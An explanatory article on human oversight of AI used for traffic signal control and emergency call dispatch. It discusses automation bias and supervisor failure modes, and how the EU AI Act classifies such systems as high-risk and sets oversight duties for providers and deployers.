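# Human oversight of AI in traffic control and emergency response: what it achieves in practice

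## What is supervised, and what makes supervision meaningful

Human oversight of AI means assigning people to watch an automated system at work and step in when it could cause harm. Traffic authorities and emergency services now use AI to time signals, review emergency calls and advise dispatchers, who take those calls and send help. These organisations usually promise that a person stays in charge, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which someone holds the role, trains for it, monitors the system and intervenes. The paper judges oversight by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe.

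In Seattle, a fire department dispatcher questions a 911 caller about a medical problem while software from the company Corti analyses the conversation. If the software classes the problem as minor, it displays a suggestion to transfer the caller to a nurse line. The caller is still talking, so the dispatcher has seconds to follow the suggestion or ignore it. *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026) reports that the department does not penalise dispatchers who ignore it.

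### How much the systems do alone

Some systems only analyse, and nothing changes on the road or in the dispatch room until somebody acts on the results. Austin, Texas, compared several vendors' video software at 26 intersections to see how well it identified near misses. The trial went well enough for the city to start developing best practices, according to the National Academies' *The Power and Promise of AI* (2026). In emergency services, such analysis is already routine. Seattle's fire department first used Corti's AI to check completed calls, because its staff can review only a small share of them, and Beekman reports that Boston's ambulance service has used it similarly.

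Advisory systems propose an action and leave a person to take it. Google Research's *Green Light* gives city engineers recommendations for signal timing, which they can accept or reject. Most of the changes are minor, such as moving a few seconds from one signal phase to another, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. Google's *Our project to reduce traffic emissions with AI has expanded* (2025) reports that the tool is in use at 114 intersections in Boston and in 18 cities in all. The Seattle prompts, live since December 2023, are also advice, but they allow much less time for a response than Green Light's recommendations, which an engineer can leave until the next day.

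Other systems act while a person watches. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *San Anselmo using AI-controlled traffic lights at busy intersection* (2026) describes a live pilot at the busiest intersection in Marin County, California. Since August 2025, an AI-based controller there has tracked cars, bicycles, buses and pedestrians and run the signals in real time. ChatCPR, an emergency counterpart still in research, coaches bystanders directly through resuscitation. Researchers at UC San Diego compared its instructions with those of dispatchers on 12 real 911 calls. The AI did better, but a test on 12 calls is only a proof of concept.

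AI agents act most independently, carrying out a task over several steps, choosing actions and using tools by themselves. Emergency services are ahead of traffic control in using them. Beekman reports that the 911 agencies of Snohomish and Kitsap counties, near Seattle, recently put AI agents on their non-emergency lines. In traffic control, a Southwest Research Institute research project that ended in October 2025 connected agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to a state transport department's live traffic management system. The agents could look up past incidents, search the documentation and bring up camera feeds, tasks that fall well short of changing a signal. The National Academies still treat an agent that routes snowploughs and adjusts their equipment as a futuristic scenario.

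A system can be in service without having been tested well. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Eleven of them built a model from past records and tested it only on data from the same source. Only two of the 18 were randomised trials. Meanwhile, 20 transport agencies and partner organisations that met in Sacramento in May 2026 had moved from discussing whether to use AI in operations to discussing how to fund, govern and staff it, according to the National Operations Center of Excellence's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report*.

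### In the loop and on the loop

With a human in the loop, the system's proposal takes effect only if a person approves it, as with Green Light and the Seattle prompts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A signal controller like San Anselmo's, with an operator watching, is an example.

The practical difference is what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If a Boston engineer never opens the dashboard, the old signal timings stay and drivers wait a little longer than necessary, but a faulty signal plan keeps running if an operator on the loop looks away.

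Keeping a human in the loop is often the safe choice, but an approval step covers only what the system proposes. The most dangerous error for software that flags suspected cardiac arrest is a missed case, which gives the dispatcher no alert to approve or reject. Approval also doesn't guarantee thought, since a person who pushes a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is still in the loop. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), a philosophical paper that grew out of the debate on autonomous weapons, argues that being in the loop is not enough for control.

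### How supervisors go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output without checking it enough. A Seattle dispatcher with automation bias would see the nurse-line prompt and stop asking questions.

Complacency means watching a system less because it has usually worked. Without any prompt, an operator whose signal controller has run well for months starts answering email. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, point out that this is partly rational, because a reliable system frees people to do other tasks. If nothing bad happens for some time, the habit can become what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness".

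Under-reliance is the opposite fault, in which the supervisor ignores or rejects correct output. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

A remedy for one of these problems can easily worsen another. Having supervisors form their own view before they see the system's helps reduce automation bias. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for a while first partly counters the output's influence, although people then like the system less. In a dispatch room, this would mean withholding the prompt until the dispatcher has entered an assessment, which takes time on every call.

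None of that helps with complacency, since there is no output to hold back. Supervisors instead need alarms, shorter spells of watching and some real work in between. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the system fail more often so that supervisors have something to catch, because they would then stop trusting the system and rely on it too little.

Supervisors who rely too little on the system need feedback on how earlier cases turned out, and fewer false alarms. If a manager instead demands a written justification for every override, meaning every decision to reject or change what the system does, overrides will probably fall, including correct ones. Sterz and colleagues expect that some supervisors who must report each override will let outputs stand when they doubt they could explain the change. A low override rate may therefore come from a good system or from intimidated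 staff, and managers cannot tell which from the rate alone.

### What a supervisor needs

Sterz and colleagues hold that a supervisor is effective only if they have causal power (they can change what happens), epistemic access (they know enough to recognise the risk and what would avert it), self-control (they are in a state to decide and follow through) and fitting intentions (they want to do the job properly). A broken stop button removes causal power. Severe lack of sleep removes self-control, and so does a job so dull that no normal person could keep their mind on it.

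The paper does not list time as a separate condition. It treats time pressure as something that undermines the listed conditions. A supervisor with a few seconds to react may not grasp the situation, and one with a split second may not reach the button. For traffic and emergency work, it makes sense to count time separately, because the employer cannot slow events down. How much time is enough depends on the judgement involved. Sterz and colleagues accept that someone who hits the stop button milliseconds before a robot would injure a worker is supervising effectively, but deciding whether a caller's chest pain can wait takes longer.

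The design of the job can wear down an overseer's willingness to supervise. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Grading in a workshop differs from working a night shift in a control room, but a night shift lasts much longer, so boredom and frustration have more time to build.

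A supervisor can meet three of the conditions, understanding, power and willingness, and still be useless if the intervention comes too late. Suppose an operator in a traffic control room is watching an AI signal controller when a fire engine gets stuck behind a queue at a red light. The operator sees it on camera and understands that the controller has not detected it. The operator is rested, wants to help, and has a working override. But the override takes effect only at the end of the current signal cycle, 90 seconds away, and the fire engine needs a green light immediately.

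Formally, this operator was in control, and an inquiry would find a trained and authorised person at the desk. Gaube and colleagues warn of this illusion, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to prevent it. Their framework helps to find the weak point by splitting the conditions into smaller questions. Monitoring depends on whether the right information is available, whether the supervisor can notice it and whether they interpret it correctly. Intervention depends on whether the supervisor is able to act and whether the action is feasible in the circumstances. The fire engine case fails only on the last of these, so the override needs rebuilding, and a training course for the operator would be a waste of money.

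Even a supervisor who meets every condition sees one case at a time. A dispatcher can reject a bad prompt, but cannot tell from their own calls whether prompts are wrong more often for callers with a particular accent. Gaube and colleagues therefore add two layers to real-time supervision, one of people who study the system's behaviour across many cases and can have it retrained or redesigned, and one of people who enforce the rules and contracts.

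Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also look beyond the person at the desk to all the people who design, buy and run a system. They set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control. The first, which they call tracking, requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, and to the facts that bear on them. They illustrate a failure with an image classifier that appeared to tell wolves from huskies but was detecting snow in the background. A signal controller that measured queues of cars well but could not detect a person in a wheelchair halfway across the road would fail in the same way, however carefully somebody watched it.

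Their second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person, who need not be the operator, must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because of the earlier choice to drink, and responsibility for a bad override can likewise trace back to whoever specified it.

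On this account, a system can be under meaningful control even if nobody approves each of its actions. Some writers on weapons reject that and insist on a human decision close in time to every attack. The looser view is hard to avoid for traffic signals, because no one could approve every change of light. The two philosophers acknowledge that requiring a system to track human reasons does not settle whose reasons count. A Seattle caller may want an ambulance at once, while the fire department wants to keep ambulances free for worse cases. Software that followed the department's reasons perfectly could satisfy both conditions and still send the caller to the wrong place.

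### What automation does to the supervisor

Bainbridge, a psychologist writing about process plants and flight decks, argued that automation itself wears away the conditions for meaningful supervision, even after an employer has provided them. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases. The operator must take over when something has already gone wrong, and so needs to be more skilled and less busy than average. But manual skill fades without use. Rarely used knowledge becomes hard to recall, and classroom teaching without practice does not replace it.

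Taking over also requires knowing what is happening right now. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out what the plant was doing. Someone who takes over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time and decides on minimal information.

Bainbridge cites laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even highly motivated people can keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for only about half an hour. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. More fundamentally, an organisation that installs a computer because it decides better than people do, and then asks a person to judge whether its decisions are acceptable, has set that person what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task".

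The argument rests more on reasoning and examples than on measurement, and it applies to some systems more than others. Seattle's dispatchers still question every medical caller themselves, so they keep most of their practice. The argument applies more strongly to signal controllers that run for months without trouble, and perhaps to the non-emergency lines in Snohomish and Kitsap. If new call-takers used to learn on the easy calls that AI agents now answer, they will need to learn another way. Bainbridge saw the same risk in the plants of the time, where former manual operators relied on skills that their successors would never acquire.

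The remedies in the paper cost money. Operators could briefly run the process by hand in each shift or, if that isn't possible, practise on a simulator. Since no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. The most reliable systems may need the largest training budgets, because their operators get the least practice on the job. Designers should also make automatic systems fail obviously, because a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

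Bainbridge argued that if a process can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs, and should not rely on the operator. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued that the process should not be built.

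## Deciding whether EU law treats the system as high-risk

Unlike Bainbridge's advice, the AI Act's oversight duty is binding, but only for high-risk systems. A road authority or ambulance service therefore has to know how its software is classified before it can know what the law requires.

Most of the detail on classification comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls them a strong indication of the Commission's approach, which national enforcement authorities should also follow. The consultation ran until 23 June, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), and no final version appears to have been published by early December. In July,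 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended some of the provisions that the draft interprets, and the regulation prevails where the two conflict.

A system can count as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under EU product law, which can include medical devices. Article 6(2) covers only the uses listed in Annex III, which include road traffic (point 2) and emergency calls and dispatch (point 5(d)). Software that sorts emergency patients may count as a medical device and so come under Article 6(1) instead.

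### What the supplier intends

Classification starts with the intended purpose, which is the use that the provider (the body that develops and supplies the system) describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider must settle this before selling the system, so software can be high-risk before anyone uses it. To be high-risk, the system must also be AI in the Act's sense, meaning that it infers from its input how to produce its output. Traffic lights that follow a timetable written by an engineer probably do not meet this definition, so they would not be high-risk.

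According to the European Commission, a provider can't avoid the high-risk classification by excluding a use in its terms of service while promoting that use elsewhere, for example in a brochure that shows dispatchers ranking calls with the software. An AI assistant marketed for every kind of work also counts as intended for high-risk uses, unless the provider excludes them clearly and consistently.

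Deployers, the bodies that use a system, should check the intended purpose stated in the provider's brochure. Under Article 25, a deployer that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can become subject to the provider's obligations. An ambulance service that buys transcription software and uses it to rank waiting calls could become responsible for technical documentation and risk management that it lacks the staff to carry out.

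### Road traffic

Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. The European Parliament and Council now define a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The European Commission's draft is narrower, requiring the system to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly, for example by detecting abnormal operation or triggering a safe stop. It excludes software that only informs, organises or optimises.

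The Commission treats AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly as high-risk because such a system limits physical harm to road users. For a more elaborate controller, which also exchanges data with vehicles and gives some of them priority, it cites the possible effects of a malfunction, including blocked ambulances and collisions between crossing streams of traffic. A European city that installed a controller like San Anselmo's should expect it to be treated as high-risk.

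The amended Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, unless their failure would endanger health and safety (Article 6(1b)). A supplier might argue that its controller qualifies for the exclusion because it only shortens queues. Its better argument is that a separate device at the junction prevents conflicting green lights, since the Commission wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. That device would stop two streams of cars from colliding, but it would not protect a pedestrian whose crossing time was too short.

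EU law does not treat traffic-flow analytics as high-risk if it triggers no change. The Commission gives the example of a platform that analyses live traffic data and offers insights, and notes that traffic systems can function without the platform.

The draft's examples are less convincing in borderline cases. It includes a live translation tool for control centres and drivers as high-risk, although the tool seems similar to the support tools it otherwise excludes. The draft excludes predictive maintenance because it is one precaution among several, yet its own list of safety functions includes detecting that worn parts need maintenance. A provider with a borderline product would do better to write down its own reasoning than to rely on the nearest example.

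Under the draft's second condition, a traffic system is high-risk only if it is meant for use by a road authority or an operator of intelligent transport systems that a member state has identified as a critical entity under a 2022 directive on the resilience of essential services. The same signal controller could then be high-risk in a capital and not in a small town, although a pedestrian could be injured as easily in either place. The Commission can answer that point 2 is aimed at large-scale danger and disruption. But the Act refers only to the directive's definition of critical infrastructure. The requirement that a member state has formally identified the entity is the Commission's interpretation, and the Court might not accept it.

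A critical entity doesn't have to reveal its status to suppliers. It can state in its tender that the system must comply with the Act, without explaining why, and so can a town that no one has identified as critical. An authority should still find out its own status before it relies on the exclusion.

### Emergency calls and dispatch

Point 5(d) covers AI that evaluates or classifies emergency calls, dispatches police, firefighters or medical help, prioritises dispatches, or triages emergency patients. It has no safety-component test or critical-entity condition, so it applies to a small rural ambulance service as well as a national one.

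Software that ranks calls to 112, the European emergency number, by urgency is clearly high-risk. The European Commission also treats software as high-risk if it listens to callers waiting in a queue and alerts a call-taker when one seems to be in mortal danger, even though the call-taker decides what to do. An assistant that listens during the conversation for signs of a life-threatening emergency is high-risk as well. A European service that bought prompts like Seattle's should expect them to be classified the same way, even if its dispatchers are free to ignore them.

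The Commission does not treat call transcription as high-risk. Its example is a tool that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out relevant keywords, so that call-takers don't have to ask panicked callers to repeat themselves. One of its high-risk examples, a system for police calls, also extracts keywords, but uses them to assess urgency. A transcription tool would begin to make that kind of assessment if it marked the words "chest pain" in red because they suggest a heart attack, instead of just printing them for the call-taker to assess. A routine software update could add such a feature and make the tool high-risk, so the contract should require the vendor to announce new features of this kind.

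AI agents on non-emergency lines, like those in Snohomish and Kitsap counties, are harder to classify. Their callers have not asked for emergency help, but some will have misjudged their situation. An agent that has to recognise those callers and pass them on is sorting emergencies from other calls. The Commission classes a chatbot as high-risk if it assesses the urgency of messages to a mental health crisis service. The cautious reading is that the non-emergency agents are high-risk too.

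Wildfire software that recommends where to send crews falls under point 5(d). In the Commission's example, the system predicts how a fire will develop and then either triggers the dispatch or clearly recommends how to allocate staff. General forecasting with no link to dispatch, such as modelling how fires might spread, falls outside the point.

### The exemptions

A system within Annex III can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3). The provider must show that the system is intended for at least one of four kinds of task:

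- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into fixed categories or detecting duplicates;
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- preparing for an assessment that someone else will make.

The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect people's rights. None of them exempts a system that profiles people, which means processing personal data automatically to evaluate things like their health, behaviour or performance at work. Software that reviews completed emergency calls, as in Seattle and Boston, might qualify under the third condition if it flags unusual decisions and leaves a reviewer to judge them. If it also scored individual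 dispatchers, it would probably lose the exemption, as the Commission concludes for recruitment software that evaluates the recruiters.

Providers decide for themselves whether their system is high-risk. They must document their reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. The European Parliament and Council simplified the registration duty in July but kept it. A buyer can look up the entry and ask the provider for its reasoning. Enforcement authorities can demand the document, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules.

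The European Commission's main example of a preparatory task in this field is producing wildfire risk data for a commander. The system interprets weather data before a probable emergency, and the commander uses the results to decide which places should get firefighters or flood barriers first. The system falls under point 5(d) but is exempt from high-risk classification.

The exempt system is hard to distinguish from the high-risk wildfire software, since both help to position crews in advance. The Commission justifies the exemption partly by noting that analysts and the commander will evaluate and confirm the priorities, but staff can also make the final decision in the high-risk example. The distinction therefore has to rest on the output. Under the draft, output is preparatory if it is a general input to the decision rather than a specific recommendation or an evaluation of the case.

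Suppose a commander has two spare crews and six valleys to protect. Given a map of wind, temperature and dry vegetation, the commander still has to work out where to send the crews, whereas "send a crew to the third valley" is clearly a recommendation. A list ranking the valleys by fire risk falls between the two. It doesn't mention crews, but a commander with two of them will look at the top two valleys. A supplier could fairly object that a map shaded from green to red is also a ranking, and that risk data without any ranking would be of little use for setting priorities.

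The draft doesn't settle this. Under the draft, scoring or ranking goes beyond a narrow procedural task, and an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome, so it is safer to treat the ranked list as high-risk. Before launch, the provider could also give commanders the same exercise with and without the ranking. If the commanders send crews to different places, the ranking influences the decision.

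The same reasoning applies at the scene of an accident. A display that shows an incident commander the casualties' locations and body temperatures can be exempt, but one that sorts casualties by urgency can't.

### Adding a person or splitting the system

According to the European Commission, having a person make the final decision has no effect on whether a system falls under Annex III, because it doesn't change what the system is for. Suppliers often stress the person's role, but the law requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also be the reason a system isn't high-risk. The person's role can matter only under Article 6(3), for instance as evidence that the software's own task is narrow or preparatory. Adding an "approve" button to software that ranks emergency calls therefore doesn't change its classification.

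This rule is sensible given automation bias, because a provider that classifies its product before the sale can't know how carefully its customers' staff will check its output.

The Commission treats the parts of a system as one system if together they materially influence an individual decision in a high-risk use, so splitting a system up doesn't avoid the high-risk classification either. The Commission applies this expressly to linked AI agents. For example, one agent might transcribe a 112 call, a second extract the address and symptoms, and a third propose a priority. The transcription agent alone would fall outside point 5(d), and the second might be exempt as procedural, but when linked, all three belong to a high-risk system. An agent that only files the transcript after the call could stay outside that system if it is genuinely separable and nothing it produces feeds into the decision.

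This matters most to organisations that assemble a system themselves. A control room that buys the three agents from different suppliers, none of whom intended a high-risk use, may become the provider of the combined system.

### Should traffic advice be outside?

The exclusion of traffic analytics is hard to reconcile with the rule that adding a person doesn't change whether a system is high-risk. Software that suggests a priority for an emergency call is high-risk even though a dispatcher decides. Yet traffic analytics is excluded partly because it doesn't directly trigger any change, which in practice means that an operator has to act on it first.

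As worded, point 5(d) of the Act covers evaluating calls, and advice about a call is an evaluation. Point 2 covers only safety components, which excludes software meant to shorten queues, whether or not a person approves its changes to the lights. That exclusion is reasonable enough for Google's Green Light, because even if engineers accepted all its small timing changes without checking them, a bad one would usually mean only a longer wait.

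It works badly for advice that is dangerous when wrong. If software recommended reopening a tunnel lane after a crash while a broken-down van was still standing in it, and a busy operator accepted, cars would drive into that lane just as they would if the software had switched the signals itself. Article 6(1b), which the European Parliament and Council added after the draft came out, makes a system a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, with no exception for systems that only give advice.

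The better reading is that traffic advice is high-risk if following a mistake could injure someone, but not if mistakes only cause delays. The final guidelines could clarify this with one more example. A supplier could still argue that the failure endangers nobody because a competent operator would notice the van. That argument assumes without evidence that the operator is a reliable safeguard. It also uses a person to take the system out of the high-risk class, which the European Commission doesn't allow elsewhere. Until the guidelines clarify the point, an authority that buys safety-critical advice can avoid the dispute by writing the high-risk requirements into the contract.

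### When the duties start

The duties for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council moved the date to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that is high-risk under product law, citing late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities. The guidelines, due on 2 February 2026, were also late, and the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that this delay played a key role in speeding the amendment through.

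The law presumes that a system complies if it meets the relevant harmonised standards, so meeting them is the simplest way for a supplier to show compliance. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which was updated that month.

Systems already in use get more time. Under Article 111(2), as amended, the Act's high-risk rules apply to an Annex III system that was on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly from that date. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing has changed. If an AI signal controller is high-risk at all, a city that installed one in 2026 and left it unchanged would have until that 2030 deadline. If the supplier significantly redesigned it in 2028,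 the rules would apply from the redesign.

The extra time applies to a model of system, so it covers every unit of that model. A supplier that lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off can keep selling identical ones. A fire service could therefore buy dispatch software in 2029 that has never met the high-risk requirements, and have only months to make it comply. A private motorway operator with an old system that was never intended for public authorities has no final deadline, and may never have to comply unless the system's design changes.

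## What Article 14 requires, and of whom

Article 14 mainly binds the company that built the AI signal controller, but the operator who oversees it works for the city, whose duties are in Article 26. Supervision can fail even when the company and the city both have their paperwork in order, so an inspector has to look at both organisations together.

### Design, aim and proportion

Under Article 14(1), providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The amendments of July 2026 did not change the article's wording, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Effective oversight requires more than a working override button, which a tester can check quickly. It also depends on whether the operator would press the button in time, which varies with the person, the workload and the time of day. *How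 to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily assess such a requirement.

Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. If dispatchers in a busy control room are likely to use an urgency ranking to decide which callers to ring back the next day, the provider has to plan for that, even if the manual describes a different use.

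Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as accuracy and risk management. A provider therefore can't sell software that often gives heart attacks too low a priority and rely on dispatchers to catch the mistakes.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A signal controller acts by itself, so it needs built-in alarms and an override. Call-ranking software does less by itself, but one wrong rank can lead to a death. Its provider might therefore also instruct the control room to have a second dispatcher review low-ranked chest-pain calls, though each measure of this kind adds to the deployer's work.

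### Five abilities and how to ask about them

Article 14(4) lists five abilities that the system must give its supervisors, "as appropriate and proportionate". An inspector could turn the five into questions for the operator or dispatcher on shift, since a manager may know only what the manual says. The article's last paragraph concerns remote biometric identification and doesn't affect signals or call ranking.

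| Supervisors must be able to | Signal control | Call ranking |
|---|---|---|
| understand the system and monitor it | Which road users do the detectors tend to miss, and how would you notice that a detector had failed? | What kinds of call does the software tend to rank too low, and how would you notice that it was getting worse? |
| stay aware of automation bias | When did you last check a camera although the controller reported no problem? | When did you last disagree with a rank, and what made you doubt it? |
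| interpret the output | The screen shows that the controller skipped a pedestrian phase. Why did it do that? | What does "priority 3" mean, and what in this call led to it? |
| disregard, override or reverse the output | Can you give a fire engine a green light without asking anyone, and how soon does the light change? | Can you move this caller to the top of the list, and can you redirect an ambulance that has already left? |
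| stop the system in a safe state | What do the lights do after you press stop, and have you ever tried it? | If the software stops now, in what order will you see the waiting calls? |

The first pair of questions is about failures because a supervisor has to recognise them. An operator needs to know that the cameras miss cyclists in low sun, but not what a neural network is. The operator can learn about such failures only if the provider discloses them, so AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, treats transparency as a precondition for oversight in its guide to Article 14.

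The Act particularly emphasises automation bias in systems that give information or recommendations, so the requirement applies more strongly to call ranking than to signal control. It defines automation bias as relying automatically or too much on a system's output, which is broad enough to include an operator who has stopped watching a reliable signal controller. But a provider that reads only the part about information and recommendations could easily overlook this kind of complacency.

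A display that explains the output is weak evidence that supervisors can interpret it. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more. In another study, people who could see how a model worked became worse at detecting its errors. If call-ranking software highlights the words behind each rank, the inspector should play the dispatcher a call that the software ranked wrongly and see whether the highlighting helps the dispatcher notice the error.

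Some outputs can be disregarded or overridden but not reversed. A dispatcher can ignore a rank or replace it, but nobody can reverse a green light that has already let cars into the junction, and an ambulance that turns round has still lost the minutes it spent driving the wrong way. Where reversal is impossible, the provider has to do more to let supervisors intervene before the output takes effect. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow for this, although a provider could also use them as an excuse for leaving out a function that was merely expensive.

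### What the deployer must do

Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. The European Commission's *Article 26* does not define these terms. Support should at least include enough colleagues on shift, proper breaks and a manager who stands by a reasonable override. Without these, even a well-trained dispatcher will eventually be too tired, or too worried about the consequences, to intervene.

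The IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, reports that teams tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. A chart can show that someone holds the role, but not that the person on duty has ever practised taking over.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and normally keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may be dangerous even when they use it as instructed, they must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. An emergency service can realistically do this only if it has a working fallback, because staff who no longer know how to prioritise calls by hand will hesitate to switch the software off.

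### Where a gap can open

Suppose the instructions for a signal controller require an operator to respond to every detector alarm within one minute. The provider has specified this measure for the deployer, a city, which has appointed a trained operator with authority to override the controller. At night, that operator also watches two tunnels and answers the phone. One night a tunnel alarm and a detector alarm sound at the same time. The operator deals with the tunnel first, and pedestrians at one junction get no green light for ten minutes.

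The city is probably in breach, because it isn't using the system as instructed. Article 26(3) lets deployers organise their own staff, but they must still carry out the measures the provider specifies. The provider may also be at fault, because it can pass on only measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out. A one-minute response is hardly appropriate if the provider knows its customers have only one operator at night.

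Such a gap is easiest to find before the purchase. In its tender, the city can ask how many alarms the provider expects and how long each takes to handle. If the controller raised 12 alarms an hour and each took four minutes, an operator would spend 48 minutes of every hour on them, and the city would know that it needed someone else for the tunnels.

Dividing oversight between the two organisations can also leave staff without the authority to intervene on their own. A provider may build an override that works within two seconds, but the ambulance service may require the shift manager's consent before anyone uses it. Training becomes outdated when the provider updates the model and the dispatchers' course still describes the old one. In its insulin pump example, AESIA advises paying special attention to training whenever a new version arrives.

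The division of duties between provider and deployer can also leave the choice between approval and monitoring unsettled. In AESIA's division of tasks, the deployer decides how much autonomy the system gets, and the provider builds the mechanisms for it. A control room that wants dispatchers to approve every ranking can't do so if the vendor's software sends the ambulance automatically, so it has to ask about this before signing the contract.

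### Writing automation bias into law

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the duty to keep supervisors aware of automation bias is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. It mentions no other bias, and the drafting history does little to explain the choice. The European Parliament had warned, referring to experiments, that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, but the final recitals do not include this explanation.

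The two legal scholars object that being aware of automation bias doesn't by itself prevent it. A provider could treat the duty as only a duty to notify, and put a sentence about the bias in the manual. A dispatcher who has read that sentence will still be tired at the end of a twelve-hour shift, and tiredness is a likely cause of the bias, along with heavy workload, complex tasks and interface design. Other remedies, such as giving each dispatcher fewer calls, can reduce the bias without teaching anyone about it. Green adds that studies have found automation bias even in people who had been trained and explicitly told to verify the output.

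The provider has the explicit duty to raise awareness of automation bias, but it controls only the software, the interface and the instructions. The ambulance service sets the shifts and the workload, but Article 26, which covers deployers, doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue for reading the competence, training and support required by Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers also have to raise awareness as far as they control the causes of the bias. They call this reading plausible, but no court can have confirmed it yet, because the duties for traffic and emergency systems don't start until December 2027.

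Their third difficulty is proving bias. If a dispatcher accepts a low rank for a caller who is having a heart attack, the dispatcher may have followed the software blindly or listened carefully and reached the same wrong conclusion. A single decision rarely shows which, so proving bias usually takes many decisions or an experiment. Re-enacting a control room's work for a court would probably cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what supervisors knew about the bias and how quickly they decided. If a dispatcher accepted forty ranks in a row within two seconds each, it would be hard to argue that anybody had reviewed them.

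To call a decision biased, a person also has to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give an example from recruitment. A provider promises that the selection rate for minority groups will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The software then selects 30% of the women and 40% of the men, so the women's rate is only 75% of the men's. This fails the provider's test, but a supervisor may still judge the result fair, and EU equality law relies more on context than on such figures.

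Emergency services are in a better position because hospital records eventually show what was wrong with many patients, but the records contain less about callers who never got an ambulance. An expert would also have to judge the dispatcher by what the caller had said at the time, which may have been very little.

A law that singles out automation bias could also encourage the opposite mistake, because providers might protect themselves by making their software express doubt so often that supervisors reject correct output. Laux and Ruschemeier infer from the Act's focus that legislators consider a wrongly rejected recommendation less of a problem than one wrongly followed. That preference may be reasonable in recruitment, where it keeps people in control of decisions about others' careers. It makes little sense for cardiac arrest alerts during emergency calls, because a dispatcher who wrongly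 rejects one may delay resuscitation.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. Testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias could be the "gold standard", but they doubt that legislators and standards bodies will require such costly testing for all high-risk systems. The cost seems justified at least for call-ranking software, since the same few dispatchers will use it thousands of times.

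### Other oversight rules, and the case against them

Green doubts that rules of this kind work. He surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress the discretion of the human decision-maker, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

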